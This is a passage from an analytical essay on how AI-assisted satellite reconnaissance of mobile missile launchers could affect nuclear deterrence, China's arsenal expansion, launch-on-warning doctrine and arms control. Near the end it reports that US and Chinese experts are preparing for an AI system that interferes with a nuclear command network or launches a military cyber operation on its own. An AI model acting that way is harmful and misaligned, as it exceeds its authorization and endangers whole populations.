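The final chance is 2 percent if k is 0.5 and 10 percent if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the danger keeps growing. These numbers are invented, but better reconnaissance would probably raise k, because a state with exposed weapons loses more by waiting until it is certain.

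### Why belief matters as much as capability

A state's reaction depends on whether it thinks an enemy can find its weapons, and it may be wrong.

| | Owner thinks its weapons are hidden | Owner thinks its weapons are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy cannot find them | Neither side has much reason to hurry | Owner goes on alert or builds more weapons unnecessarily |
| Enemy can find them | Enemy may be tempted to strike, and owner takes no precautions | Both sides have reason to fear waiting |

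A state can't see the software an enemy uses to search satellite images for its launchers. The enemy would also have trouble reassuring it, because the enemy could prove that it had found a launcher by producing a photograph but has no comparable way to prove that it hasn't found one.

States that can find an enemy's forces also have good reasons to keep that ability secret. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, note that some capabilities, unlike a new tank, stop working once the enemy knows enough to counter them. American leaders kept their success in tracking Soviet submarines secret for this reason. After spies revealed it, the Soviet Union adapted, and the United States took years to recover part of its advantage.

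Green and Long suggest that, when deciding whether to reveal a capability, governments consider whether it is unique and how easily the enemy could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses quite easily, so secrecy made sense. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration disclosed intercepted Soviet radio conversations to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist changing their procedures.

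Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, similarly find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it can be duplicated and when the rival may struggle to counter it. A rival could often counter software that finds mobile launchers easily, using nets, decoys and new driving routines, so the software's owner would probably keep it secret. A state like China would then have to guess how well it performs, and a cautious military planner would tend toward a high estimate.

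Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, suggests demonstrating a military capability while hiding its technical details. In the 1980s, the United States similarly let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding Soviet spies false information about how they worked. In 1988, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to defeat stealth. With AI reconnaissance, the United States could send China photographs of hidden Chinese launchers without explaining how it had found them. But China could then change many of its routines at once, and it would have new reasons to fear an attack.

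Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons states might reveal secret capabilities during crises: to avoid direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The timing could increase the danger, because in all three cases the rival would already fear war when it learned that its missiles were exposed. It might back down, but it might also put its forces on higher alert.

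Secrecy also causes problems inside the government that keeps the secret. Green and Long explain that only a few very busy American officials have access to all the secret programs. Even in classified wargames, players may have to accept without proof that a secret weapon works, and one participant called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that people who never practice with a secret system under realistic conditions may use it badly. A president could therefore first hear about a new way to find Chinese launchers during a crisis, from a small group whose claims few other experts could check.

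### China's larger and better-protected arsenal

A state that fears its nuclear forces could be located might build more weapons, keep them on higher alert, launch on warning, attack satellites, or let commanders or machines order retaliation. China is the most useful test case because its arsenal is changing quickly and its researchers have written about the threat.

According to Stanciuc, the more than 100 Chinese studies that the New York Times reviewed in November 2026 include a warning from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Mobile launchers would then have much less time to move before a strike. If a submarine's missile takes 14 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 1,200–2,700 square kilometers after the slower decision,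 but only about 340 after the faster one. If each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, the minimum number needed to cover the area would fall from 42–96 to 12. But a president would have to approve such an attack almost immediately or in advance, and faster software can't make that choice easier.

These studies are good evidence that Chinese specialists are worried, but weaker evidence of what drives Chinese policy. Military researchers everywhere have an incentive to emphasize a rival's strengths, partly because threats attract funding. However, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the risks are a major concern in Beijing, and Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said that Beijing thinks AI is making its missiles much harder to protect.

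*China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026), a Reuters report, describes satellite images showing more than 80 pads that mobile missile launchers and air-defense batteries might use. The pads are near bunkers, communications sites and buildings that may house electronic warfare equipment, in a network that covers thousands of square kilometers of desert. Some security scholars told Reuters that China appears to be building the network so that no American first strike could reliably prevent retaliation.

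The pads don't prove that China fears AI in particular. An attacker already knows where the silos are, so air defenses and jammers would be useful there even if mobile launchers were perfectly hidden. If mobile launchers use the pads, an attacker will have more places to watch and hit. A state whose main concern was satellites would probably also want more tunnels, or more submarines at sea. China did test a long-range submarine-launched missile in July 2026, but a single test could be part of normal development.

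The timing of China's buildup also suggests causes other than AI. Gottemoeller (2021) discussed China's new silos in *The Standstill Conundrum*, before most of the recent progress in AI. American missile defenses and accurate warheads already gave China reasons to expand. A larger force makes sense against all of these threats, as Schelling's arithmetic shows. Suppose a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. To reduce the defender to 100 missiles, the attacker needs about 200 if the defender starts with 200, about 800 if it starts with 400, and about 2,400 if it starts with 800.

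*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) uses Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s, China's leaders have sized and shaped their arsenal according to which country they considered the main adversary. On this view, a force built to deter the Soviet Union had become inadequate against the United States. Many people in Washington instead see the arsenal's growth as a sprint toward equality with the United States. Zhang's political explanation is compatible with fear of AI, because the United States also leads the world in AI and satellites. But it implies that China might have expanded its arsenal even if American sensors had stopped improving.

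The expansion also affects American beliefs. The Pentagon calls China's recent military buildup "historic" in its latest annual report on the country's military (Noury 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). American planners may respond to a larger Chinese arsenal with better reconnaissance, which may convince Chinese planners that they were right to worry. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, thinks that widening gaps in how the two countries see each other are shaping their nuclear relationship more than deliberate strategy is.

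### Launch on warning

Launching on warning can protect weapons that an enemy has already found. If the missiles leave before enemy warheads arrive, the attack hits empty silos. A potential attacker therefore expects to suffer almost as much if it strikes first as if it waits, so it needs a stronger reason to strike. But a state that launches on warning might start a nuclear war because of a false alarm.

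Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that China's sensors and chain of command show a change in doctrine more clearly than its warhead count does. Russian President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system. The US Defense Department says Chinese satellites can detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds and alert a command center within three to four minutes. China's leaders would then have about 25 minutes to confirm the attack, decide and fire if a land-based missile took half an hour to arrive, or about 10 minutes if a submarine's missile took 14.

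How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each hour of giving a convincing false alarm, which works out to about one every 11 years. The odds of an attack in the table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of an attack in a given hour | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
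| Ordinary peacetime | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |
| Serious tension | 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| War seems close | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

A missile warning that is almost certainly false in peacetime is probably real when war seems close. If leaders wrongly believe that their exposed missiles have tempted the enemy to attack, they will overestimate the chance that a warning is real. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles.

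AI could reduce false alarms by comparing data from several sensors. But an AI-based warning system could make unfamiliar mistakes, and officers would have only minutes to notice them. Much would depend on whether leaders used a more accurate system to wait for better evidence or to fire sooner.

China does not seem ready to launch its whole force this way, since Kristensen and colleagues think it stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. China might plan to mount the warheads in a crisis, but American satellites could detect some of that activity, and analysts might take it for preparation to attack.

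China's interest in launch on warning can also be explained without fear of AI reconnaissance. In 2013, a Chinese military textbook discussed launching after a confirmed enemy launch. Accurate warheads can destroy China's new silos, which gave it a reason to launch on warning whether or not AI could find its mobile launchers. Better tracking would strengthen that reason, because the mobile launchers would no longer be a reliable backup.

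The Soviet Union built warning satellites and radars during the Cold War, and Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine says it might use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data about incoming ballistic missiles. The United States has also long had the option of launching its silo-based missiles before enemy warheads land. None of these policies began as a response to AI, but AI could make governments less willing to give them up.

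### Attacks on satellites and automated retaliation

If satellites can find launchers, disabling the satellites may seem safer than firing missiles that carry warheads. China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test, and Russia did the same in 2021. In 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Russia denied. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many satellites at once, so it would be more effective against large constellations than missiles that destroy one satellite at a time.

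States could be pursuing these anti-satellite programs to prepare for conventional war, even if they don't fear for their nuclear launchers. Satellites help American forces find ships and help Ukrainian forces communicate and choose targets. No country has yet destroyed another's satellite in a war, so the evidence shows only that states are preparing to do so. An attack on warning or reconnaissance satellites could increase the victim's fear of a nuclear strike, even if the attacker only wanted to move a few trucks without being seen.

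American missile defenses also help explain Russia's most unusual new weapons. In 2018, Putin presented Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as answers to those defenses. Both are meant to get past them after launch, but do little to stop an enemy from finding the vehicles and submarines that carry the weapons.

Delegated or automated retaliation would make a surprise attack on leaders less useful. In 2022, North Korea adopted a law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, probably mainly because it fears that South Korea and the United States would try to kill its leader. The law doesn't specify whether people or machines would carry out the strike. China's emphasis on political control suggests that it is less likely to delegate or automate retaliation. There is no good public evidence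 that any government has given an AI system authority to order a nuclear launch.

Several countries are responding in the predicted ways, but most of these responses began before AI could do much to find hidden weapons. They fit a broader fear of accurate weapons, missile defenses and better sensors. China's published research is the clearest sign that AI has become part of that fear.

### How better reconnaissance could prevent a war

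Reconnaissance can also show that no attack is coming. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow flights over each other's territory, a plan he called "open skies". Schelling saw this as a way for a state to reassure its enemy as well as itself. A government that isn't planning a surprise attack benefits if its enemy can verify that.

In the threshold model, better sensors can therefore lower p as well as D1. Suppose leaders with poor sensors have a threshold of 90 percent and put the chance of attack at 40 percent. Better sensors cut the threshold to 30 percent, so the leaders would prefer to strike first if their estimate stayed at 40 percent. But if the sensors also show that the enemy's launchers are in their garages and its bombers are unarmed, the estimate might fall to 5 percent, and the leaders would still prefer to wait. If the sensors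 show launchers driving into the forest, the estimate might rise to 50 percent, well above the new threshold.

Better sensors could help keep quiet periods calm but make crises more dangerous. A state may disperse its launchers only to protect them, but satellite images can't show whether it is doing that or preparing to attack. AI might help by comparing the movements with years of earlier exercises, but it would have few examples of preparation for a real nuclear attack, and the state could disguise its preparations as an exercise.

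Better warning can also help the other side. Schelling compares two distrustful nuclear powers to business partners who need separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it. A state with good warning satellites might likewise benefit from helping a rival avoid false alarms. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint center in Moscow for sharing missile warning data, but they never opened it. The plan would be hard to revive now because each side would worry that its data would reveal the limits of its sensors, or that the other might send false data in a crisis.

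The case for treaties is stronger because counting weapons takes much less information than destroying them. An inspector needs an occasional clear look at declared bases, while an attacker has to know where each launcher is within minutes. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, relied on this difference. On request, a state had to display some of its truck-mounted launchers in the open at their bases for several hours so the other side's satellites could count them, after which the launchers could disperse.

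Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, points out that the sensors and AI that make forces vulnerable can also help verify limits on them. AI could compare images of many bases, look for undeclared construction and flag launchers that seem to be missing. Governments could share such images after a delay, when they would still help with counting but be too old for targeting. Better verification could make states less likely to assume that a rival is secretly building more weapons, though it would not remove the danger from sensors that also provide current positions.

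Some theorists think the danger of a nuclear first strike also has a benefit. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, presents a model in which a state's incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically reduces the chance of conventional war, because leaders fear that even a small war could become nuclear. This is plausible, but if a conventional war starts anyway, through an accident or a misjudgment, the same incentive will make it much more likely to become nuclear.

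Gottemoeller makes the related suggestion that equal vulnerability might eventually be stabilizing. She expects the main nuclear powers to lose concealment at roughly the same time, in the 2040s, with dangerous differences between them before then. Her forecast looks too pessimistic about American submarines in the open ocean, which are hard to find. Equal exposure could also make matters worse, and both sides would be safer if their weapons were equally well hidden. Ellsberg thought that each side's fear of the other mattered most when both had low thresholds for striking. In Schelling's model, even a modest chance of irrational attack can then make both sides strike.

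### Agreements and other restraints

Gottemoeller writes that states can respond militarily by improving concealment and decoys, defending their launchers against attack, or keeping them ready to fire at short notice. She doubts that any defense would be perfect and also recommends negotiating. Three kinds of agreement might help: promises not to target retaliatory forces, exchanges of information, and limits on weapons or technology.

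States could easily promise not to target some of each other's forces, but such a promise would be hard to trust. The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes. After a similar promise about mobile launchers, an attacker would still have the maps and movement records it had already collected. The promise might still give officials a reason to reject new weapons designed mainly for a first strike.

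Exchanging information would be more useful in an unexpected crisis. States could announce missile tests and large exercises, explain why launchers were moving, and maintain reliable communication between leaders. An announcement made before satellites detect the movement is somewhat easier to believe than an explanation afterward, though a government could still lie. States could take these steps without revealing exactly where the launchers are going.

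Limits on reconnaissance technology face bigger obstacles. States can count each other's satellites but can't inspect every program that analyzes the images. The same radar satellites also track warships, monitor treaties and support conventional forces, so a strict limit would deprive their owners of much more than a first-strike option. Private companies would also continue to sell images. Limits on weapons are easier to check than limits on software, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

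Submarines may be better suited to restraint, because an attack submarine has to be close to the boat it is following. The United States could agree to keep its attack submarines out of parts of the waters where Russian and Chinese missile submarines patrol. An attack submarine moving quietly at 10 km/h would need about 50 hours to reach a patrol area 500 km from the boundary. The defender would have more time to respond, and an accidental collision would be less likely.

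Enforcement would be difficult because a state that detected an intruder could not complain without revealing how good its sonar was, a version of the problem Green and Long describe. The United States would also give up more than Russia or China, because its own missile submarines are already safe in the open ocean and in a war it would want to sink Chinese attack submarines in some of the same waters. China might have to offer something in return, such as limits on its land-based missiles or a promise not to attack American warning satellites. A narrower agreement not to follow missile submarines as they left port in peacetime would require both sides to give up less, but it would still be hard to verify.

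Schelling thought the United States had to search for ways to detect submarines, because it couldn't let the Soviet Union find a way first. But he also thought Americans should hope the search failed, since both sides would be safer if neither could find the other's submarines. Supporters of damage limitation would disagree, so any agreement to protect an enemy's submarines would face opposition at home and distrust abroad.

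Counting missiles can't solve some of the problems AI raises. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that US and Chinese experts want their governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network or launching a military cyber operation. Leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the action. According to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026), the proposal builds on the principle, endorsed by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024, that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That principle rules out automated launch, but a person could still order a launch because of a mistaken AI warning.

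Countries can exercise some restraint without an agreement. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling (2005) argues that working with an enemy to prevent surprise attack can be part of a sensible military policy. China could keep more launchers hidden without putting warheads on all of them. The United States could avoid deploying weapons useful mainly in a first strike and avoid following Chinese missile submarines during a crisis. Each could do this without trusting the other, provided it kept enough protected weapons.
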